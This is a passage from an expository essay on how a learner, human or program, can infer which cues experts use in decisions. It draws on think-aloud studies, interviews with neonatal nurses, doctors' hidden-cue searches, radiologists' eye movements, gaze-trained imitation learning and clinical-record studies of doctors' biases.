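Even a complete record of the expert's thoughts would not tell the learner which cues she used, because she may mention a cue that makes no difference to the mark she gives. Her silence about a cue is also weak evidence that she ignored it, since people tend to stop talking when a task gets hard. Thinking aloud therefore gives the learner a list of cues to test, though it may omit those she recognised at a glance.

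### When speaking changes the decision

Ericsson and Simon accept that asking for explanations can change how people think. They describe an unpublished study by Baranowski, in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgements. Some worked silently both times. Others had to talk during the second series, and the experimenter asked questions whenever a case seemed to need more explanation. The talking group took two or three times as long as the silent group. Formulas fitted to the talking group's judgements in one series also predicted their judgements in the other series less well than in the silent group, which suggests that talking had changed how much weight they gave each cue.

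Plain thinking aloud should be safer. Ericsson and Simon argue that it may slow people down a little but shouldn't otherwise affect them, as long as their thoughts are already in words and the task doesn't overload short-term memory. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested this on 24 students. The students solved anagrams, added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and completed visual patterns from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. They also chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, where the right answer was the one with the higher average payout.

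| Task | Average time, silent | Average time, thinking aloud | Effect of thinking aloud on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 14 percentage points lower |
| Anagrams | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds | no significant change |
| Gambles | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds | 20 percentage points higher |
| Visual patterns | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds | no significant change |

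The slowing was statistically significant for anagrams and gambles. According to the theory, addition could cause trouble because it fills short-term memory with partial results, and the visual patterns could cause trouble because students must translate them into words. But the patterns caused no detectable trouble, and accuracy changed most on the gambles, for which the theory predicted no trouble.

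Russo and colleagues suggest that students who knew someone would hear their mistakes gave up shortcuts and did the tedious multiplication. They offer this only as speculation, and each figure in the table comes from six students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Similarly, a doctor who normally checks cholesterol and diabetes and then decides might work through the whole screen when someone is recording her. The learner would then acquire a policy the doctor follows only when observed. That policy might be better than her usual one, but it would predict her ordinary decisions less well.

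Comparing the doctor's decisions with and without speech is a partial safeguard. Russo and colleagues recommend a silent comparison group. With a single doctor, the learner could have her judge some patients silently and similar ones aloud, then compare the captured weights. Checking that she prescribes equally often wouldn't be enough. Russo and colleagues mention an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud changed how people compared products but not which ones they chose.

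An expert can instead decide in silence and describe her thoughts afterwards. Russo and colleagues also tested this, with students who described their thoughts immediately after each problem. Those who could see only the answer they had given made 74% fewer statements about the visual patterns than students who thought aloud, and 25% fewer about addition. On the addition problems, they mostly left out the early steps, making 0.6 statements per problem about them, compared with 3.6 for students who thought aloud. The difference was smaller for the final steps, at 0.9 compared with 1.2. If doctors forget in the same way, the learner will hear their conclusions but miss the cues they started from.

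Other students could see the problem again while they reported. For addition, they described 5.2 early steps per problem, while students thinking aloud mentioned 3.6. Russo and colleagues suspect that they were reconstructing the steps, since anyone can work them out by looking at the sum. Some of the extra steps may have been real ones that the students thinking aloud didn't have time to mention, and there is no perfect record of anyone's thoughts to check against. But the result is another reason to ask a doctor what she remembers before handing back the patient's file.

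### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people cannot put into words. He started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that we can know more than we can tell. We can pick out a familiar face among thousands, but usually can't say how. Polanyi thought that we rely on the features while attending to the face, so the features can guide us even when we can't list them.

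In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi describes a medical student attending lectures on chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and the radiologist seems to be making up the rest. After several weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the lungs and then the signs of disease. He had to see enough X-rays before the radiologist's words meant much to him, but he would hardly have learned what to look for without the commentary.

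Polanyi also thought that an apprentice who watches a master can pick up rules that the master doesn't know she follows. This is perhaps the best reason to copy what experts do as well as what they say. But an apprentice can also pick up rules that the master doesn't follow, as the driving program did with the brake light, and a master who can't state her own rules may be slow to notice the mistake.

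How much an expert can tell us also depends on how we ask. Polanyi himself points out that the police can help a witness convey a face by offering a collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. A witness who couldn't describe the nose can still recognise one like it. Similarly, an expert who can't explain something in her own words may still be able to convey it if asked in a different way.

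In 1983, the psychologist Paul Johnson called this problem the "paradox of expertise". As people become better at a task, they lose awareness of what they know, so the most skilled people may be the least able to explain their skill. His medical example was a physician who taught students a different way of reasoning from the one he used to diagnose patients. When Johnson pointed this out, the physician said he already knew. He said he had no idea how he made a diagnosis but needed something to teach, so he thought up plausible methods and hoped the students would turn them into ones that worked.

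Unlike that physician, who knew that his lectures didn't describe his practice, surgeons who leave out steps may not realise it. In a study published in 2014, Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. To find out what was missing, they interviewed three other surgeons in detail and compiled a full list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions.

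The researchers then interviewed the three teachers, who were all surgeons. The surgeons gave 44% of the steps on average when they described the operation freely, and further questions raised this to 66%. Even with the further questions, a learner who interviewed only one of these surgeons would have missed about a third of the steps.

Three surgeons is a very small sample, and the figures depend on the list, which came from other surgeons' accounts. A teacher who "omitted" a step may sometimes not perform it. Teachers also reasonably skip things they expect students to know. Neither point seems likely to explain why nearly three-quarters of the decisions were missing, because beginners usually most need to hear when to do something.

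Once someone has identified the right cues, doctors may need very little further instruction. Luchins describes an attempt by Green and Mehr to improve how trainee family doctors decided which patients with suspected heart attacks to admit to coronary care. The trainees had been admitting 90% of them. Green and Mehr planned to give the trainees a pocket calculator and a card with a formula based on seven findings, and to take the card away later. The trainees' decisions improved when they had only heard about the card, and remained better after it was taken away. In Luchins's view, they had learned which cues to focus on and ignored the mathematics.

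Improvement that begins before the treatment is hard to attribute to it, because the trainees may have taken more care once they knew someone was studying them. The useful cues also came from patients' records, where researchers could check them against which patients had actually had a heart attack. An expert's list of cues would need a similar check.

Telling people the rules doesn't always work well. Luchins describes experiments in which people learned to recognise strings of letters that followed an invented grammar. Trying to work out the rules early on could make them worse at the task when the grammar was complicated, but explicit rules helped when they were few or obvious. By analogy, a doctor's description should be most useful to a learner when the doctor relies on a few cues that are easy to name.

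### One baby at a time

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method for interviewing experts who can't readily state their rules. The interviewer asks about one real incident and goes over it several times with increasingly specific questions. The method grew out of a technique that John Flanagan described in 1954. To find out what made pilots disoriented, for example, researchers asked each pilot to recall a time it had happened, and then to say what they had seen, heard or felt. Ericsson and Simon favour questions about a particular event because people answering them have less need to theorise about what they generally do.

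Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in 1993 with nurses who cared for premature and sick newborn babies. These nurses sometimes realised that a baby had an infection before tests confirmed it, and tended to attribute this to intuition. When they went through specific incidents, they named about 70 signs that had alerted them. More than a third of these were missing from the medical and training literature of the time. This is the best evidence in this section for asking experts, because the nurses can't have been repeating the literature when they named those missing signs, though they could have learned some of them from one another.

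Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied the same method to necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. Early treatment is vital, but nearly every early sign also turns up in babies who don't have the disease. She studied 14 nurses with at least five years in neonatal intensive care, whose managers had nominated them as experts, and five nurses with one to three years there. Each interview took up to two hours and went as follows:

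1. The nurse recalled a baby in whom she had suspected the disease and been right.
2. She and the interviewers drew a timeline of the incident, marking each point at which her view of the baby had changed.
3. For each point, the interviewers asked what she had noticed, suspected and done.
4. She then recalled a baby whom she had wrongly suspected of having the disease, and one in whom she had missed the early signs.

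The fourth step is a valuable precaution because a nurse who knows that a baby turned out to be ill may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. If she mentions the same signs when describing her false alarms, they probably did influence her, even if they predict the disease poorly.

The incidents contained 117 changes of view. For each one, Militello's coders recorded the signs, the nurse's level of concern, whether she suspected the disease and what she did. Two coders working separately agreed well on the signs (kappa = .81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on the nurses' actions (.50). This agreement shows that the coders understood the transcripts similarly, but a nurse could still have been wrong about what alerted her.

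The nursing textbooks mostly listed abdominal signs, without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses also paid attention to the rest of the baby, including changes in colour and activity, pauses in breathing, and how the baby looked. Militello condensed their accounts into a few rules:

- One or two early abdominal signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, make the nurse suspicious, and she looks for more.
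- Two or more early abdominal signs together with signs of infection usually lead her to tell a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, makes her call a doctor immediately.

These rules describe how the signs combine, which a list of ratings can't do. But Militello built them from how often nurses mentioned each sign, and that is a rough guide to how much a sign influenced them. The percentages below show how often three early signs came up at each level of concern:

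| Sign | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling belly | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
| Fluid drawn back from the stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Hidden blood in the stool | 11% | 40% | 19% | 12% |

Nurses mentioned all three less often at the highest level than at the second. By then they had probably already mentioned a swollen belly and moved on to something more serious, rather than come to find it reassuring.

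Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced and less experienced nurses. Two years may be long enough to learn these strategies, as she suggests, but with only five nurses in the second group, she could easily have missed a difference. Both groups may also have described what neonatal nurses generally believe. Interviewing nurses in their first month would help separate these explanations, as would asking the experts what they think a colleague looks for.

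### Checking what the interviews produce

A list of signs involves two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the signs predict the disease. To test it, researchers would have to record the signs in every baby on a ward before anyone knows who will fall ill. Interviews about memorable cases can't provide this information, because nurses have no reason to remember the many babies whose bellies swelled slightly and then went down again.

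Invented cases can test the other claim, that the nurses use the signs. Suppose a researcher describes two babies with the same swelling belly and the same hidden blood, but says that one has also turned pale. By Militello's rules, the nurse should usually alert a doctor about the pale baby and keep watching the other. If she treats both alike in case after case, she probably doesn't use the change in colour as she said she does. Some signs would be hard to test in writing. "The look of the baby" is one of Militello's categories, and the researcher would need photographs or film to vary it.

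Many researchers have relied on experts' opinion of the results instead. The plan for one research grant, summarised on the funding database Grantome, was to condense interviews with nurses into a profile of their decisions and have experienced and novice nurses judge whether it was valid and useful. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes a newer project that used such interviews to write realistic training scenarios about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The project team then consulted specialists in repeated rounds until they agreed on what the training should contain. This is a sensible way to design a course, but it can't establish which signs nurses act on. The family doctors in Harries's study agreed with each other more closely in their stated policies than in their decisions, and a panel of nurses might do the same.

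A stricter check is to give the expert's account to someone who has no other information. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Wilson in which people learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later they sorted the items again from their written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. These new sorts resembled each other more than they resembled the original ones, so people had known something they hadn't written down. But they had left out little, since all the sorts agreed closely.

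A program trained on a clinician's spoken or written reasoning could take the stranger's place. The researcher would train a second program on the same cases without the reasoning, then give both programs new patients and compare their decisions with hers. If the first program matches her better, her words contained useful information that her decisions alone didn't reveal. It wouldn't be enough for the program to produce explanations that sound like hers, because Johnson's physician could do that too, and his didn't describe how he made a diagnosis.

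## Eye movements and information search

A doctor's account of her decisions can be wrong because she has forgotten how she made them, or because she reports what she was taught rather than what she did. A record of where she looked avoids both problems, and she is unlikely to plan her eye movements to make a good impression. But the record shows only what she looked at, so the learner still has to work out which of that information she used.

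Researchers collect such records in two ways. In eye tracking, a camera follows the eyes as they jump from place to place. We see fine detail only near the centre of our gaze, so researchers treat a pause, called a fixation, as a sign that the person was inspecting that spot. In a hidden-cue task, the person sees only the names of the cues and has to open each one to learn its value. This shows for certain which values the person never saw, but not how long they thought about each cue. Harries chose hidden cues because she tested doctors at their workplaces, and eye-tracking equipment was too bulky and expensive to bring.

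### Thirteen hidden cues

About ten months after the first study, 30 of the Plymouth doctors judged 100 of the same patients again for a lipid-lowering drug. This time the screen showed only the thirteen labels, such as "diabetes" and "personality". The doctor pressed a bar on a special keyboard to reveal an item, which then stayed on the screen. Harries asked the doctors to open only the items they thought necessary, in the order that seemed natural. Once a doctor pressed "Ready to make decision", she could open nothing more for that patient and had to give her mark.

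Hiding the cues seems to have changed the doctors' decisions very little. Their average mark was 33% both times, and a weighted sum fitted their marks about equally well. A doctor's two marks for the same patient correlated at .48, compared with .35 when doctors repeated part of the original task unchanged.

A typical doctor opened between six and seven cues per patient, but only about four detectably influenced the marks:

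| Cue | Share of patients for whom doctors opened it | Doctors (of 30) whose marks it detectably influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 96% | 26 |
| Age | 84% | 11 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 15 |
| Smoking | 63% | 12 |
| Family history of heart disease | 59% | 9 |
| Attitude to treatment | 57% | 18 |
| Hypertension | 56% | 8 |
| Sex | 46% | 6 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 44% | 9 |
| Compliance with advice on diet | 37% | 4 |
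| Weight | 27% | 6 |
| Occupation | 10% | 2 |
| Personality | 9% | 2 |

Doctors opened the label for age far more often than the one for attitude, but attitude influenced more of them. A doctor may check a patient's age out of habit, and ask about his attitude only once she is seriously considering the drug. The order of the labels may also have contributed, since age was third on the list and attitude eleventh.

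One doctor opened the same five cues for every patient: cholesterol, age, diabetes, compliance and family history. A learner who knew this could rule out the other eight cues for these decisions, leaving 32 possible sets of used cues instead of 8,192. The learner would still be wrong to assume that the doctor used all five, because compliance and family history had weights of only .02 and .03.

The record of openings also reveals some errors in the captured policies. According to the regression, occupation influenced two doctors and personality influenced two others. Harries's figures for individual doctors show that none of these four opened that cue for more than four patients, and two never opened it. These weights are almost certainly due to chance. With thirteen cues and 30 doctors, a test at the 5% level should give a dozen or so such errors, and nobody could have identified these four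 without the record of openings.

The number of cues a doctor opens may also help to show how she decides. If she stops at the first good reason to prescribe, as in the matching heuristic, she should open fewer cues for the patients she treats. Only three doctors clearly showed this pattern. Twenty opened more cues for patients they were more likely to treat. Harries takes this to mean that they were looking for reasons not to prescribe and stopped when they found one. They may also have checked more carefully before starting a patient on treatment.

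But search patterns are a poor guide to how a doctor combines cues. Some researchers had assumed that people who look at the same cues in every case are adding them up. If they were right, a weighted sum should fit worst for the doctors who varied most in how many cues they opened, but Harries found no significant relationship (a correlation of −.12, after allowing for how consistent each doctor was).

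### Rating what one looked at

Harries ran this study mainly to find out why doctors over-rate so many cues. She reasoned that people can't directly experience how much a cue affects a hundred decisions, but may remember which cues they attended to. If they base their ratings on that memory, the ratings should correspond better to the cues they look at than to the cues they use.

Harries compared the figures for 19 doctors, after excluding ten whose policies seemed to have changed since the first study and one whose marks did not fit any formula well. The ratings the doctors had given the cues ten months earlier correlated .65 with how often they opened each cue, but only .46 with the cue weights inferred from the same 100 decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* concludes that the doctors may know how much they attend to each piece of information but not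 how much it affects their decisions.

This would explain why a doctor can sincerely say that family history mattered. She checked it for most of her patients and perhaps thought about it, so she remembers it as part of her decision. She has no similar memory of how it affected her marks, which she could find out only by comparing many patients.

However, the doctors gave their ratings before they opened any cues, so they can't have been remembering these openings. The explanation works only if they looked at much the same cues in the first study, when all thirteen were on the screen and nobody recorded where they looked. Harries accepts that the doctors' idea of what a good doctor considers could equally explain the openings and the ratings. Asking for ratings straight after a hidden-cue task would be a better test, especially if the researcher made some doctors open a cue they normally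 ignore. If their ratings of that cue rose but its weight in their judgments didn't, memory of looking would be the likely reason.

Measurement error may also explain part of the difference between .65 and .46. Harries could count openings exactly but had to estimate each weight from 100 marks, and errors in those estimates lower their correlations with other measures.

The doctors' cue openings were about as informative as their ratings in showing what information they used. Among the same 19 doctors, openings correlated .59 with the weights from the hidden-cue task, and ratings correlated .55 with the weights from the original task. A learner can therefore reasonably watch what a doctor looks up instead of asking her, but watching doesn't seem to be much better.

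### Missed nodules and a gorilla

Radiologists often look straight at a sign of disease and fail to report it. In the 1970s Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they sorted the missed nodules:

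| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | never fixated the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | fixated within 2.8° of it for less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% |
| Decision | fixated within 2.8° of it for longer than that | about 45% |

On a screen 65 cm away, 2.8° is about 3 cm. The idea behind the cut-off is that a radiologist who moves on quickly never picked the nodule out from the background, while one who looks for longer saw something and decided it was harmless. Counting both cases, radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they did not report.

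The distinction between the last two types is doubtful. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time cut-off may put errors in the wrong class. The proportion of each error type also depends on the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, researchers found almost no search errors when people inspected a colon by moving through a three-dimensional reconstruction of it, and most misses were failures of recognition.

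The learner can't solve this problem by counting only long looks. The review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports that observers looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second, and that they looked at the missed nodules they fixated for an average of 3.1 seconds. Their fixations also clustered densely on harmless spots that they wrongly reported as nodules. A long look therefore suggests that the radiologist found something worth considering, but not what they concluded about it.

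Radiologists also differ in how often they report what they look at. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes a study in which radiologists searched lung CT scans for 157 nodules. One radiologist reported 47 of the 100 nodules that their gaze passed close to. Another reported 103 of 124. A learner who had only the eye movements would greatly overestimate how many nodules the first radiologist reported.

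People can even look at something large and strange without noticing it. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, although 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also covers experiments in which the unexpected object, unlike the gorilla, was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

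Expertise may make this kind of blindness more common. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because the gorilla was largely irrelevant to matching the prints and experts filter out what they don't need. If they are right, an expert's gaze could be a worse guide than a novice's to what affects the decision, because the expert ignores more of what she looks at.

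### Seeing without looking

Experts also use information that they haven't looked at directly. In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to search the film. They still recognised 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. An eye tracker would have recorded little more than a stare at one spot, which wouldn't show which part of the film had looked wrong.

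Radiologists usually need to look closely at a small nodule to identify it. In the CT study, 990 of the 992 nodules they correctly reported were within 50 pixels of a point they had looked at. But they may have used peripheral vision to decide where to look. They searched an average of only 27% of the lung tissue, yet the areas they searched contained between 55% and 91% of the nodules. If they had searched at random, those areas would have contained roughly 27% of the nodules. Knowing where nodules tend to occur may explain some of the difference, but the nodules themselves probably also drew the radiologists' eyes.

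An expert's eyes may even respond to a sign that she doesn't consciously detect. In a comparison described in another Diagnostic Imaging report, radiologists looked longer at nodules they failed to report than at healthy lung tissue, while medical students didn't. The radiologists' eye movements therefore contained information about disease that was missing from their reports, and a learner could use it to find likely nodules. The radiologists may be able to use it too. The review of lung cancer detection mentions that performance improved by 16% when observers took a second look at an image with the places they had dwelt on marked, though a second look might have helped a little even without the marks.

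Given these results, gaze is valuable for finding disease but harder to use for copying decisions. A missed nodule affected the radiologist's gaze but not her report. Reproducing her reports therefore means leaving the nodule out, though it is worth investigating for anyone trying to improve on them.

Hidden-cue tasks avoid the problem of peripheral vision because a doctor can't glimpse a closed item. They also exclude the first impression a real patient makes when walking in, which may be one of the things a learner most wants to understand.

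### Clones trained on human gaze

Machine-learning researchers have used gaze to prevent causal misidentification, hoping that a clone will ignore nuisance cues if it concentrates on the places where a person looked. The method called *GABRIL* does this in four steps:

1. Record where a person looks while playing a game or driving in a simulator.
2. Turn the gaze for each picture into a mask, which is bright where the person looked and dark elsewhere. The mask also includes fainter, wider spots for where they looked shortly before and afterwards, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter.
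3. Measure which parts of the picture produce the most activity in the clone's image-processing layers, and make a second map from that.
4. Train the clone to predict the person's actions while keeping the two maps similar.

The loss combines the two aims:

$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat g_i - g_i\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss, $g_i$ is the gaze mask for picture $i$, $\hat g_i$ is the clone's own map, $N$ is the number of pictures and $M$ is the number of points in each mask. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the training gives to matching the gaze. The clone needs gaze only during training, so it can later act without an eye tracker.

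*GABRIL* supports this with a proof that assumes that changes in nuisance cues do not affect the expert's gaze, and that the clone's choice of action depends only on what the gaze mask contains. The paper concedes that experts can be distracted and that a clone limited to the mask's contents would often play badly, so the loss encourages the clone to follow the gaze without requiring it to.

The team recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They trained clones on the ordinary games and on versions that, like those of de Haan and colleagues, displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Using gaze data raised the clones' scores by an average of 13% in the ordinary games and 27% in the altered ones. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares this improvement with that of other methods and is not an increase in scores.

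The results varied a great deal between games:

| Game | Ordinary clone | Gaze-trained clone | Ordinary clone, previous action on screen | Gaze-trained clone, previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 8,646 | 9,306 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 1,123 | 263 | 437 |
| Seaquest | 506 | 675 | 406 | 568 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 12,759 | 9,177 | 9,166 |

In Q*bert, training with gaze recovered a little under half of the score that the clone lost because of the misleading cue, but in Road Runner it recovered none. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained clone still did worse with the previous action on the screen than an ordinary clone did without it. Training with gaze seems to have reduced the clones' reliance on the misleading cue in many games, but probably didn't eliminate it.

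The team also trained clones on 71 minutes of simulated driving. Using gaze data improved the clones' driving score by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on new ones. The gains are modest, but recording gaze required no extra effort from the drivers beyond sitting in front of the tracker.

Gaze data can't help much when a nuisance cue is in the same place as a cue the expert uses. For example, a clone that attends only to the road can still learn to repeat the driver's last action. *GABRIL* states that its method isn't designed to solve this problem. Similarly, a radiologist may look at a spot because of its ragged edge, while a clone trained on her gaze learns to respond to the spot's brightness.

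### What the clone gains from gaze

The improvement in scores doesn't establish that people look at the cues they use. Gaze would also help a clone if people looked at many irrelevant things but rarely at the nuisance cue that was misleading it. In the altered Atari games, players mostly ignoring the indicator on the screen would be enough to improve the scores.

Some methods achieve similar gains without gaze. One, OREO, hides whole objects from the clone at random during training, so that the clone can't depend too heavily on any one of them. In the ordinary games OREO improved scores by 13%, as much as gaze did. In the altered games it improved them by 11%, compared with 27% for gaze, so gaze supplied something useful there that OREO didn't. Combining the two methods improved scores by 22% in the ordinary games and 29% in the altered ones.

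*GazeAct* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using robots that learn from people who steer them remotely. Some robots trained with the operators' real gaze, and others with substitutes, such as a mask centred on the middle of the picture or one highlighting whatever stood out visually. The substitutes helped with some tasks, so part of the benefit comes from focusing a robot on a limited area. But real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so it provides information about the task that these general-purpose masks don't.

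That information is most useful as a hint. In *GazeAct*, robots did best when $\lambda$ was only 0.001, and with a value of 10 they did worse than robots trained without gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that a weak preference for human gaze worked best, and that the gains carried over to real robots. It suggests that a robot must be free to depart from human gaze when something else works better. For example, a program that had to weight cues by how often the Plymouth doctors opened them would give age more weight than the patient's attitude, and would often prescribe differently from the doctors.

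Much the same applies to training models on radiologists' gaze. In 2021 Alexandros Karargyris and colleagues published a radiologist's eye movements and dictated reports for 1,083 chest X-rays, for others to use in training image models. A model trained on this gaze data may learn to ignore a hospital's label in the corner of the film, which radiologists have little reason to study. But the gaze mask will be bright over a reported nodule, a missed nodule and a harmless shadow alike, so the model still has to learn from the reports which of them mattered.

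*GABRIL* also presents its clones' maps as explanations of their decisions. In one example, the map of a clone turning left at a junction is bright over an approaching bicycle. This is weak evidence that the clone gives way because of the bicycle, since its training rewarded it for producing maps that look like human gaze. A more convincing test would be to remove the bicycle from the picture and see whether the clone drives on, and then to do the same for the human driver.

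## Evidence from clinical records

A program that learns to treat patients by imitation would normally get its demonstrations from hospital records, which contain far more decisions than any doctor would make about patients described on paper. But the cues in those records are correlated, and much of what the doctor saw and heard is missing. Researchers have still used records to detect influences that doctors would be unlikely to name, and to show that doctors respond to information missing from the data.

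### Two weeks either side of a birthday

Suppose surgeons are more reluctant to operate on people "in their eighties" than on people "in their seventies". Comparing all patients in their seventies with all those in their eighties can't show this, because the older group is frailer. The solution is to compare patients just either side of the line. If $c$ is the 80th birthday, the effect of crossing it is

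$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} P(\text{operation} \mid \text{age } x) \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} P(\text{operation} \mid \text{age } x)$$

which is the rate of operations just after the birthday minus the rate just before. A person's health hardly changes in those few days, so a jump in the rate must come from something else. The method requires that nothing else relevant, such as a rule about insurance, changes at the same age.

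In *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020) applied this to US Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 2006 and 2012. In bypass surgery, the surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a blocked artery. No clinical guideline recommended performing this surgery less often on patients aged 80 or over.

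| | Admitted in the two weeks before turning 80 | Admitted in the two weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,426 | 5,036 |
| Had bypass surgery | 308 (7.0%) | 265 (5.3%) |
| Died within 30 days (adjusted) | 17.7% | 19.8% |

The surgery rate fell by 1.7 percentage points at the 80th birthday (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). It did not fall similarly at the 77th to 79th or 81st to 83rd birthdays, which suggests that the new first digit mattered rather than birthdays in general.

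Some of the figures are puzzling, though. About 14% more patients arrived in the two weeks after the birthday than in the two weeks before, when we would expect roughly equal numbers. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, but if the extra patients were all unsuitable for surgery, the surgery rate among the rest would have fallen only to 6.0%, a drop that chance could more easily explain. The missing operations also can't account for the whole difference in deaths. Even if every one of them would have saved a life within 30 days, mortality would have risen by 1.7 points, not 2.1. According to PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag might influence who undergoes*, George Tolis, who directs bypass surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, thought the analysis wasn't detailed enough to show whether he needed to worry.

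The economist Stephen Coussens examined more than five million records of emergency patients and found a similar jump at 40, an age that doctors use as a rough guide to who might be having a heart attack. According to Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023), doctors tested for heart attacks nearly 10% more often in patients who had recently turned 40 than in patients who were about to.

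These effects are on groups, so they don't show how individual surgeons behaved. The rate of bypass surgery fell by about a quarter at 80, which could mean that every surgeon became somewhat more cautious, or that a quarter of surgeons stopped operating on patients who had turned 80 and the rest didn't change. Some of the reluctance may have come from the patients. Anupam Jena, one of Olenski's colleagues, told Advisory Board (2020) that the influence is subconscious, but nobody asked the surgeons. Most would surely have said that they considered age, and some might have said that they avoid operating on people in their eighties. It seems less likely that a surgeon would have said that a patient's recent 80th birthday changed the decision.

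### The previous delivery

What happened to one patient may also influence a doctor's decisions about another. In a 2021 study in *Science*, the economist Manasvini Singh examined more than 86,000 births attended by 231 doctors. The records covered 21 years at two academic hospitals, she writes in *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* (The Conversation). After a complication, doctors were slightly more likely to switch delivery methods for their next patient. If the complication occurred in a caesarean, for example, they were 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery.

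From one mother's haemorrhage, a doctor can learn almost nothing about what the next mother needs, so the change is probably a reaction to the bad experience. In Quartz's *Previous deliveries influence a doctor's choice of a C-section*, Singh said that each doctor has a personal threshold for performing a caesarean, and that a complicated vaginal delivery may lower it a little. She added that her study hadn't focused on how the influence works. Another possibility is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) studied this habit in emergency doctors.

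Neither a doctor nor a learner who had only her deliveries to study could detect an effect this small. The doctors in the study averaged about 370 deliveries each. Suppose that 40 of one doctor's deliveries followed a complicated caesarean, and that she would ordinarily have delivered 28 of those babies vaginally. A 3.4% increase would add about one vaginal delivery.

### A feeling that something is wrong

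Doctors are also well aware of some influences that they can't explain or don't write down. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covers 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why.

They assessed 3,369 of the children as not severely ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about two of the six, and about 44 of the other 3,363. The likelihood ratio is therefore

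$$\frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5$$

so uneasiness was about 25 times as common among the children who turned out to be seriously ill. Because this rests on only two children, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 8 to 82. Acting on the feeling every time would have meant 44 false alarms to catch two cases.

The doctors couldn't always explain the feeling, but it was related to things other people could observe. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family*, which covers reasons for delay in getting sick children to hospital, lists a history of convulsions, the parents' concern, and the child's appearance, breathing and drowsiness. These links were found statistically, much as a captured policy is, rather than taken from the doctors' explanations. According to the review, the doctors didn't always act on the feeling. When an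 uneasy doctor sends a child home, a learner can't tell from her decision that she was uneasy, and when she refers the child, the referral can't be explained from the rest of the file.

Gut feeling was less predictive in other studies. Among 162 children in a paediatric emergency department, its likelihood ratio for a serious bacterial infection was only 3.1. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* describes a much larger English study, in which 518 clinicians assessed 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections. Gut feeling was associated with signs such as pallor, rapid breathing and crackles in the chest, and with more antibiotics and referrals. But it was no longer associated with children coming back in a worse state after the researchers adjusted for the other factors linked to it.

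The feeling may therefore be mostly a summary of signs that someone could write down. That would help a learner whose records include pallor and crackles. Many records omit such signs, and then the doctor's unexplained feeling is the only evidence of what she noticed.

### Patients who look identical on file

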